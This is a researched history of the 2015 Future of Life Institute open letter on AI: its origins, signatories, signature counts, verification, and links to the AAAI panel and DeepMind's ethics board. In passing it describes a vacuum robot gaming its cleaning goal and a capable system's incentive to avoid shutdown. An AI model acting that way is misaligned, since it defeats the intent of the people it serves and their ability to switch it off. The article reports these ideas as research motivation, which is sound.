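# Who signed the 2015 Future of Life Institute open letter on AI, and what their signatures meant

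## The letter and the meeting it came from

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a four-paragraph open letter whose signers called for more research on making artificial intelligence (AI) reliable and good for society. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit then less than a year old, released it on 11 January 2015, six days after a closed conference in Puerto Rico ended. Some signers ran AI laboratories or presided over the field's learned societies. Others, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, did no AI research but had recently warned the public that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The text was mild enough for all of them to agree to, so a signature alone does not show what worried the signer.

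### Superintelligence, existential risk and AI safety

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation later recovered.

The argument connecting the two ideas starts with an AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version might then improve itself again, and faster, in a process that writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. If the designers had specified the system's goals badly, people would face something much cleverer than themselves that was working towards the wrong end. The physicist and FLI president Max Tegmark (2015) illustrated in *Let's Get Prepared!*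 why this danger does not require malice. He observed that humans do not generally hate ants, but an anthill on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam is in trouble.

AI safety is research on getting AI systems to do what people want, and it covers ordinary failures too. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The software works perfectly, but its designers asked for the wrong thing. The paper then applies similar reasoning to far more capable machines. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot finish the task once it is turned off. A computer scientist could spend a career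 in AI safety working on problems like the vacuum cleaner's without ever believing in superintelligence.

### The argument in late 2014

AI had begun to advance quickly after a long period of slow progress. In the week of the letter, CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, described rapid gains in image and speech recognition, robot movement and self-driving cars, and credited them to deep learning and other statistical methods. Google had bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014.

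That same year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might come to surpass people and what could go wrong. Hawking and Tegmark wrote an article with the physicist Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They held that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", as quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so the worried side included at least one eminent AI researcher before the letter.

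Musk and Hawking got most of the attention, though. In August 2014 Musk speculated in a tweet, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* quotes, that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk named AI as probably humanity's biggest existential threat, in reply to a question from the audience, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He added that developing it was like "summoning the demon", the phrase that Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, put in the headline. Hawking's turn came in early December. The interviewer in the 

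The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* records that Hawking was asked about an upgrade to the software he used to communicate, and replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Two of the year's most quoted warnings, including this one, were answers to questions at occasions that had little to do with AI research.

Many people who worked in AI found this exasperating. Rodney Brooks, who had built robots at iRobot and then at Rethink Robotics, complained in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that the alarm came from prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". He argued that deep learning lets a machine pick out pictures of cats without giving it any idea of what a cat is, let alone intentions of its own. He thought malevolent AI was probably centuries off. Oren Etzioni, head of the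 Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, accused Musk and Hawking of confusing intelligence with autonomy. In a piece excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that expecting an AI to start pursuing its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Etzioni also feared that frightened people might constrain a technology that could save lives.

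*Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a similar split among experts over Hawking's remarks. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no data to support it. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, said full AI was many decades away. Bostrom expected "significant existential risks" from machines that surpass people, but he too said the threat was not immediate.

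Much of this quarrel was about what to conclude from not knowing when human-level AI would arrive. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of the date, made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and the predictions tended strongly to place the event 15 to 25 years after they were made. Brooks concluded that nobody knows, which fits a little awkwardly with his own estimate of centuries, and that worrying was a waste of time. To Russell and colleagues, bad forecasts were also a reason to distrust a confident "never", since Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell and colleagues thought a non-negligible chance of building such machines was enough to justify a modest research budget, much as a homeowner buys insurance against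 a fire that will probably never happen. That seems a good answer to the charge that the research is pointless, but it gives no reason to think the danger is close or likely.

Etzioni's calculator example raises the separate question of whether a machine needs a will of its own to be dangerous. Tegmark replied to arguments of this kind that programmers already give many AI systems goals to attain. The vacuum cleaner dumps the dirt even though it has no desires.

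### The institute and its conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT on 24 May 2014, and its *Our history* dates its founding to that month. The evening was a panel discussion on the benefits and risks of new technology, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) describes subjects ranging from synthetic biology to AI. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, gave FLI's purpose as responsible innovation and reducing existential risk. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, still described FLI as "volunteer-run" after the letter came out.

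None of the Future of Life Institute's five founders held a post in AI research. They were Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who researched developmental psychology at Boston University; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to several groups studying existential risk.

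The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Tallinn had co-founded, provided money and organisational support. People working in AI did much of the planning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific committee, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and research directors from Google and Microsoft.

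According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), roughly 70 researchers attended the meeting. FLI invited no reporters and gave the press no notice, although it had been planning the event for at least six months. It applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. After the letter appeared, the organisers still would not provide a complete list of attendees. They later published a list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), which contains 77 short biographies, including those of lawyers, investors and Google's general counsel. A group photograph shows a few more attendees, such as the writer Sam Harris. Hawking appears in neither, nor do Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning. All four signed the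 letter, so its signers were not limited to people who attended the meeting.

Only one of the five main sessions was about superintelligence. The others covered the field in general, jobs and the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, and law and ethics. The superintelligence session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", included Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk, as well as Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who doubted that such an explosion was much of a worry.

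Tegmark reported afterwards that most AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50 percent. He gave no count, and these were invited guests at a meeting about AI's future, so the figure is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thought. Popular Science's writer asserted, also without a count, that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence formed an "extreme minority". Both statements could be true, since someone may expect human-level AI in forty years without expecting it to be catastrophic.

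### What FLI published

The letter begins by describing how AI research came to concentrate on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and lists recent successes such as speech recognition and machine translation. It says that commercial rewards now attract more investment, that there is broad agreement that progress is steady, and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. The signers therefore think researchers should study how to gain those benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They recommend expanded research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They also want economists, lawyers and philosophers to take part. They close by calling such research important and timely, and say that concrete work can start at once. The text does not contain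 the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk".

The letter had a longer paper attached, the research priorities document, which gave examples of research the signers might support. János Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI contributed heavily to the document's first version, and conference attendees commented on it. The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's site (2015).

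In the version that Russell and colleagues later published in *AI Magazine*, the first half covers near-term matters: unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and software that engineers can verify and secure. The second half considers machines that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. It discusses an intelligence explosion only near the end, where it quotes a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US-based society of AI researchers. The panel's members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had chaired the panel, both signed the letter.

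The letter was public by 11 January 2015, although FLI's web page for it now shows 28 October 2015. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) are both dated 11 January, and CSER already counted over 70 signers. On 12 January, Statt (2015) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* that FLI had issued the letter on Sunday, 11 January. FLI's page about the January conference also has an October date, so the later dates probably reflect work on the website.

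### Why it mattered that AI researchers signed

Brooks's complaint about people "in tech but not AI" applied fairly well to FLI, which included two cosmologists and a Skype engineer. A letter signed only by them, Hawking and Musk would have been easy to dismiss. Tegmark recalls that when somebody at the conference mentioned the claim that people who worry about AI don't understand how computers work, the AI researchers there laughed hard. People outside the room couldn't hear that, but they could check a public list of signatories that included the president of AAAI and the founders of DeepMind.

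FLI also needed these people to do the research. Tasks such as verifying a learning system, or designing one that allows itself to be shut down, require computer scientists, who were unlikely to take them up if they saw the whole subject as an attack on their field. Russell and colleagues vigorously reject the label "anti-AI", which they say some critics had given the agenda.

Researchers, however, had a different motive for signing. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems. Krakovna wanted it to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. An expert's signature was meant in this sense as reassurance, but beside Hawking's and Musk's warnings it looked like confirmation that the experts were frightened too, which was roughly how CNET's headline about protecting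 mankind from machines presented it. Popular Science's writer, who had mocked that coverage and found the letter "bloodless", added an update within days, when Musk pledged $10 million for research through FLI and talked of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover.

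## How signatures were collected, checked and counted

People at the Puerto Rico conference signed first. Conn (2015) wrote in FLI's year-in-review newsletter, *2015*, that about 80 people attended and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". That is probably a slight overstatement, because CSER counted only about 70 signers on 11 January, including Hawking, who had not attended. Unless CSER's count was very rough, a few attendees had not signed by then.

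### From a closed meeting to an open form

In the first days, a person more or less had to know the organisers to sign. Hawking could sign from Cambridge because he, like Musk, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Board members were not added to the letter automatically, and The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported that the actor Morgan Freeman, who was also on the board, had not signed.

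Once the letter was online, FLI let the public sign it too. A few days after the release, a writer for the website io9 reported in Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* that hundreds of people had signed. The writer had signed too, and gave readers a link to do the same. This was probably George Dvorsky, an io9 contributing editor listed among the prominent signers. In March, Cecilia Tilli, a Future of Humanity Institute researcher who had signed in January, wrote in Slate that "anyone can now sign" (*Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, Tilli 2015). The word "now" fits a letter that had started out in a closed group.

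Signers supplied their own job descriptions. *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's quarterly, printed the text in its Winter 2015 issue as a letter to the editor from Russell and colleagues. The editor's note lists twenty occupations among the signers, including computer scientists, statisticians, engineers and economists, but also journalists, artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. It adds that many AAAI Fellows, researchers whom the society has honoured, had signed. The editor gave no numbers for the Fellows or for any occupation.

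Other descriptions of the signatories were more flattering. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) announced that two of the university's faculty had joined "hundreds of other researchers". CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000 "technologists and researchers", and Conn wrote at the end of the year of "thousands of top minds in science, academia and industry". None of them gave a breakdown to support these descriptions. The io9 writer's word, "people", was safer because the form was open and the list included one or two filmmakers.

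### The running total

No one seems to have published a day-by-day count, but news reports and FLI's own pages give enough figures to reconstruct roughly how the number of signers grew. The date of CIO's figure is the hardest to establish. The article had appeared by 1 February, when *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed CIO among the outlets that had covered the letter. FLI's announcement of 11 January, also by Galef, lists CIO too, but FLI must have added that line later, because The Register counted only a little over 150 signers on 12 January. Slate had published Tilli's article by 9 March, when another website reposted its opening.

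| Date | Signatures | Rough share of 11,251 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | 0.6% | CSER |
| 12 January 2015 | more than 150 | 1.3% | The Register |
| 14 January 2015 | "hundreds" | unclear | University of Washington |
| By 1 February 2015 | more than 1,000 | 9% | CIO |
| By 9 March 2015 | more than 6,000 | 53% | Tilli |
| Press time for the Winter 2015 issue | nearly 7,000 | 62% | Editor's note to Russell and colleagues in *AI Magazine* |
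| Undated, but later than the magazine's figure | over 8,000 | 71% | Text of FLI's web page for Russell and colleagues |
| 2026 | 11,251 | 100% | Counter on the same web page |

More than half of the signatures came in the first eight weeks or so after the release, averaging over a hundred a day. The pace then fell sharply, with fewer than 1,000 people signing between Tilli's article and the magazine's press time. If the Winter issue went to press in the autumn, that averages a handful a day.

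The remaining 4,000 or more signatures are harder to date. They came after the magazine went to press, so well over a third of the signers joined after the letter had dropped out of the news. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, an index of the institute's letters, invites visitors to sign several of them, including this one, which allowed people to go on signing for years. The total was already 11,251 in a version of the index whose newest entry is from February 2024, and it is the same in 2026, so the signing has evidently stopped. Some late signers may have been reacting to AI systems that did not exist in January 2015. The total of 11,251 is therefore a poor measure of how many people supported the letter when it came out.

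FLI's page for the letter shows two signature totals. The figure of 11,251 is in a box at the top, where other FLI letters have similar counters. "Over 8,000" appears in the sentence introducing the prominent names. Most likely, someone wrote that sentence when the figure was accurate and nobody updated it.

The date on the same page, 28 October 2015, fits the explanation that FLI was reworking its website. Conn dated the new site to October, and *FLI November Newsletter* (Conn, 2015) introduced it on 18 November. Other dates in the index are late too. It lists FLI's letter on autonomous weapons under 9 February 2016, although Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh had announced that letter at a conference in July 2015. It lists the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI from a January 2017 conference, under 11 August of that year. A reader who took the October date as the AI letter's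 launch date might think it opened with 11,251 signatures.

### The two published lists

Two selections of names have circulated more widely than the full list. FLI's prominent list has 86 names and the printed list in *AI Magazine* has 112. The first 85 names are the same in both, in the same order. The last name on FLI's list is Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, who is not on the magazine's list. The magazine's other 27 names include Tilli and four of FLI's founders.

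The 86 names on FLI's prominent list make up less than 0.8 percent of the 11,251 signers. The two lists combined contain 113 people, or about 1 percent. Nearly everything written about who signed the letter concerns these 113 people.

The names printed in the magazine cannot be in the order in which people signed, although its editor describes them as the earliest signers, "reproduced in order and as they signed". Tegmark is 100th in the magazine, but CSER named Tegmark as a signer on 11 January, when it had counted only a little over 70. Krakovna, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark, also founders of FLI, are near the end too. CSER's announcement also provides weaker evidence. It does not mention LeCun, Hinton or Bengio, who are 11th, 12th and 13th in print, and it would have been odd to leave out such famous names if they had already signed.

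Someone seems to have grouped the first 56 signatories by background. The first 35 worked or studied in AI, starting with Russell and several heads of learned societies. Among them, the three founders of DeepMind are listed together, followed by the two founders of Vicarious, another AI company. The next 11 signatories are entrepreneurs and well-known scholars, and the ten after that are mostly from institutes that studied the risks of advanced AI. There is no clear grouping after the 56th name. Three DeepMind employees appear at 58th, 65th and 68th, with unrelated people between them, and this part of the list may well be in the order the signatures arrived.

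The editor may have meant, more loosely, that the magazine had kept the order of FLI's list and the signers' own descriptions of themselves. But someone had also tidied the descriptions. Five researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute have the same one, including the words "Oxford Martin School" in brackets.

The order of the names matters mainly because the journal used it to assign authorship. Its citation record credits the letter to the first ten signatories, from Russell to Scott Phoenix of Vicarious. The suggested citation therefore makes Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who is eighth, an author of the letter, but leaves out LeCun, who is just below the first ten. This was probably a clerical shortcut to fill the database's author field, and it is not evidence that these ten people wrote the text. A signatory's place on the list also doesn't reflect how much work they did. Kramár,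 who contributed heavily to the research priorities document, is 92nd in print. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is 93rd, and his university reported that he also gave the document substantial input.

### Checking that signers were real

On its page for the full list, the Future of Life Institute now describes two levels of checking. Every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the institute's data vetting team. The institute calls a signature "verified" only if its staff have also been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared their support online.

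An email check proves very little. The organiser usually sends a link to the address the signer typed in, and the signer clicks on it. This shows that somebody controls the inbox, but not that the person is a professor or has the name they entered. A prankster with a free email account could pass this check, leaving only the human reviewer to catch the false signature.

It is unclear which of these checks FLI made in 2015. The list page is dated early February 2016, but it also advertises letters from 2023 and later (Future of Life Institute, 2016). FLI has clearly changed the page since 2016, so the date doesn't establish how old the procedure is. The explanation of verification looks like standard text that FLI added to several pages at once, because the list page for another letter, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), has exactly the same wording, including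 a line accidentally pasted in twice.

The best-known names have better evidence behind them than any stated procedure. Many of these signers had just spent several days with the organisers. Others confirmed their signatures in public, as Tilli did in Slate, or their institutions did so for them, as the University of Washington did for Calo and the computer scientist Daniel Weld. CSER vouched for its three founders and four of its advisers, including Hawking and Musk. *AI Magazine* also went to members of the society whose president, Tom Dietterich, was second on the list, and they would very likely have noticed a forged signature from a leading AI researcher. This evidence does not cover the other eleven thousand or so names, most of which came from people FLI had no reason to know.

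FLI had trouble with false signatures on a later letter. In March 2023 it published the pause letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Names from the public form soon appeared on the published list, including false entries for Xi Jinping, the president of China, and LeCun, who had to tell people that he had not signed and did not agree with the letter. FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its checkers could catch up, so people who really had signed also had to wait to see their names. It also added a notice that it had directly verified the names near the top. The pause letter eventually reached 31,810 signatures.

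Xi's name was an obvious joke, but LeCun's was plausible, and it misrepresented a leading researcher's position in a live dispute. Each false name can misrepresent someone in this way, but false names barely affect the total. If one in ten of the signatures on the 2015 letter were fake or duplicated, which is a pessimistic guess with no data behind it, more than 10,000 would still be real. The Future of Life Institute gives an address on its Asilomar Principles page for people who believe it has added their signature in error. People can report an error only if they find out about it, as LeCun did. A little-known lecturer whose name a stranger had typed into the form in 2015 might never have heard about it.

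### Separate counts for AI researchers

A bigger limitation of the 11,251 total is that it counts AI researchers and members of the public together. When FLI published a letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, the organisers counted AI and robotics researchers separately from other signers. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported over 1,000 such researchers on 28 July. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, gave over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others, already more people than the January letter has ever attracted. By the end of December, according to Conn, the figures were over 3,000 and over 17,000. Researchers made up about 13 percent of the signers on 29 July and about 15 percent by the end of the year.

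FLI kept the practice for the Asilomar Principles in 2017. An early count had 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so researchers made up about a third of the total. A later count had 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to the 5,720 in FLI's index. The researchers' share had fallen to 31 percent.

If the 2015 letter had the same mix as one of these lists, between about 1,500 and 3,800 of its signers would be AI researchers, though the true number could lie outside that range. The weapons letter drew a much larger public, while the Principles, like the 2015 letter, came out of a conference full of specialists. Neither Tegmark nor Conn explained how FLI decided who counted as a researcher. Going through the full list and sorting signers by how they described themselves could give a better estimate, although a description such as "innovator" is hard to classify.

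## AI researchers who signed, from universities and companies

Nobody knows how many of the 11,251 signers were AI researchers, but the two published lists name several dozen, and many of them held office in the field's organizations. The printed list includes Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was president of the AAAI in January 2015, and four former presidents: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia and Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester. It gives only Kautz's university and doesn't mention that he was president from 2010 to 2012.

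Francesca Rossi, who worked at Padua and Harvard, was president of IJCAI, which runs the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department, chaired the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, a federation of national societies. The sitting heads of the main American, European and international AI bodies had therefore all signed a letter organised by people from outside the field.

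Several signers ran or had founded journals. Dan Roth of the University of Illinois was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of AI Research*, Klaus-Dieter Althoff of the *German Journal on Artificial Intelligence*, and Moshe Vardi of *Communications of the ACM*, which is read across computer science. Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT had founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. FLI wanted researchers to treat AI safety as an ordinary technical subject, and it may have helped that people who decided what got published did not object.

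More AI students had probably read Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig than any other signers. They wrote the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It was used at 1,200 universities, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post from a few months after the letter. Russell taught at Berkeley, and Norvig was a director of research at Google.

Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Google and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Many of their colleagues had given up on the approach before it began producing the advances in speech and image recognition that the letter praises. Other academic signers worked in quite separate parts of the field, such as robot vision (Andrew Davison of Imperial College London) and case-based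 reasoning, in which a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to an earlier one (Althoff). A shared technical outlook therefore probably does not explain why they signed.

Roughly 25 of the 112 people on the printed list held senior university posts in AI or computer science, and four more were graduate students in computing. Only six academics on the list worked outside North America and Britain, one each in Italy, Germany, Spain, Slovakia, Greece and Australia. Neither published list includes anyone from a university in Asia.

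### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The first five people on the printed list all have an AAAI role in their descriptions, except Russell. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell are listed as co-chairs of the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which the signers also mention in the letter as an earlier effort of the same kind. Horvitz set up the panel of 25 established researchers while he was AAAI president, and AAAI still has a page about it with their names and instructions.

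Part of the panel's job was to respond to two ideas from outside mainstream AI research. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s that a sufficiently clever machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later predicted a "singularity", a point after which machine intelligence would change the world beyond recognition. Vinge was on the printed list in 2015, as a professor emeritus of computer science.

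The members divided into three groups and talked by email and telephone for several months. Nineteen of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they liked the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility for their work, but had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place". They did not want readers to take the comparison much further, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments and had an urgent decision to make. AI researchers were in no such position, and openly called their field's pace somewhat disappointing.

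David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the group that considered loss of control. Its members reviewed the writing on intelligence explosions and doubted that one was coming, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested that AI researchers should tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explain why scientists felt comfortable. But some panellists wanted more work to define an intelligence explosion and distinguish its possible versions, so that researchers could estimate how likely each one was. The whole group saw value in better ways to understand and verify how complicated systems would behave.

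Another group, which dealt with nearer-term problems, thought AI could do more to protect people's privacy and wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to a human. Its members also worried about how criminals or hostile governments might use AI. Future malware, for example, might study a person for a long time and then secretly do something harmful. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack at the time, but they thought defensive research should begin before one happened. The remaining group considered law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, whether machines should select targets in war, and what happens when people respond emotionally to machines that only appear to have feelings.

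Horvitz and Selman presented the work to other researchers in July 2009 at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena. The IJCAI (2009) programme lists them as moderators and six panel members as speakers, including Dietterich, Mitchell and David Parkes of Harvard. Five of the eight are on the printed 2015 list.

The panel seems never to have finished its final report. Horvitz and Selman called their August 2009 text an interim summary, and three years later the same text appeared in an academic book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). Two of the book's editors, Amnon Eden and James Moor, are also on the printed list. Horvitz turned the one-year study into a permanent one, based at Stanford. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that project back to the AAAI panel. He had therefore committed to long-term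 research on AI's effects before FLI held its conference.

The letter's reference to the panel is a little misleading on its own. The letter correctly cites the panel as an example of researchers thinking about AI's benefit to society, but does not mention how sceptical the members were. A reader who did not go on to the research priorities document might have assumed that the AAAI set up the panel because its members were alarmed. Horvitz and Selman wrote almost the opposite, that the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

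Even so, the panel prepared its members to sign. They had already agreed in 2009 that researchers should work on keeping complex systems from doing unexpected things, which is very close to what the letter's signers mean by "robust". A panellist who thought an intelligence explosion was a fantasy could sign in 2015 without changing his or her mind.

But Selman reported that some researchers had changed their minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk in Puerto Rico, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he said, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently. His main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would tell the machine what was in front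 of it, and nothing could. Even Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once computers could see and hear, all the older methods became far more useful.

Selman also admitted that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He still saw large gaps in 2015. For example, machines had trouble with a sentence about a ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", though any person knows that "it" is the table.

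Selman found no agreement among his colleagues on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban the worst of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He preferred built-in safeguards. Engineers might prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits, or they might have a separate AI monitor it. The signers recommend this kind of research, which probably explains why Selman found the letter acceptable better than the fear of superintelligence does. However, his "good fraction" is only his own impression, and he gave no figure.

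Eight of the 25 panel members are on the printed list: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Mackworth, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. One of the other 17, David Waltz, had died in 2012. Eight is a lot for such a small group, but it doesn't show that serving on the panel led people to sign, because they were prominent researchers interested in the subject and FLI would probably have approached them anyway.

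### Signers from companies

The table shows how many people on the printed list gave each company as their employer. It covers every AI or computing company with two or more signers, plus Facebook.

| Employer | Signers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, owned by Google | 7 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Laurent Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back, Tom Schaul |
| Rest of Google | 8 | Peter Norvig, Geoffrey Hinton (also at Toronto), Ilya Sutskever, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Vincent Vanhoucke, Boris Debic, Steve Crossan, Charina Choi |
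| Microsoft | 2 | Eric Horvitz, Christopher Bishop |
| IBM | 2 | Guruduth Banavar, Grady Booch |
| Vicarious | 2 | Dileep George, Scott Phoenix |
| Sentient Technologies | 2 | Babak Hodjat, Antoine Blondeau |
| Facebook | 1 | Yann LeCun |

Google's 15 people make up about 13 percent of the printed list and outnumber the other five companies' signers combined. Google's share was already about the same on 11 January, when CSER counted the three founders of DeepMind and about six more Google employees among the 70 or so signers. At least one of the 15 was not an AI researcher, since Debic's title was Chief History Officer. Crossan and Choi gave no job title.

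The signatures don't show that people at Google were more worried about AI than people at Microsoft. Google had spent the previous few years hiring well-known AI researchers and buying AI companies, so any list of prominent researchers would include many of its staff. DeepMind's founders had also helped plan the Puerto Rico conference and could easily have mentioned the letter to colleagues. Four of the seven DeepMind signers were employees less well known than the founders, and nothing is known about how they came to sign.

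Fewer people signed from the other companies, but some were senior. LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Horvitz was a research director at Microsoft, and Banavar was vice-president for cognitive computing at IBM Research. The two signers from Vicarious, a start-up, were its founders. Etzioni, who headed a non-profit institute, had attacked Musk's and Hawking's warnings weeks earlier, yet he is 15th on the list.

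Nvidia's Jen-Hsun (Jensen) Huang appears only on FLI's list of prominent signatories, not on the magazine's printed list. Nvidia's graphics chips had become the standard hardware for training neural networks, so Huang had an obvious commercial interest in the public trusting the field. He may have signed after the magazine's editor copied the names, or FLI may have noticed his signature late. The letter on FLI's website has no dates next to the names.

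Nobody on either list gave Amazon or Baidu as an employer. Baidu's absence is more noticeable because Selman named it in his slides, along with Google and Facebook, as a source of commercial investment in AI on an unprecedented scale.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had made demands about the safe use of AI before they signed anything for FLI. When they sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, one of their conditions was that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology.

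Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what could have worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on an ethics board. Google had just bought seven robotics companies in one month, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military, so DeepMind's founders may have feared their work would end up in weapons. They might also have feared for humanity's survival, or just been taking a sensible precaution. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that its researcher Stuart Armstrong, who later signed the letter, welcomed the board. His short-term worries were sudden job losses and mass surveillance.

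*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for the magazine *1843*, gave the fullest account five years after the sale. Hassabis had founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. He spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, and according to a person familiar with the deal, the two sides signed a contract during that time called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind ever created AGI, the contract would give the ethics board control of the core technology, and Google could not take it over on its own. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

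Both sources were anonymous, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract. It told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days, but did not confirm the terms. Since nobody has published the contract, it is hard to judge whether it would have been enforceable against a parent company that provided all of DeepMind's funding.

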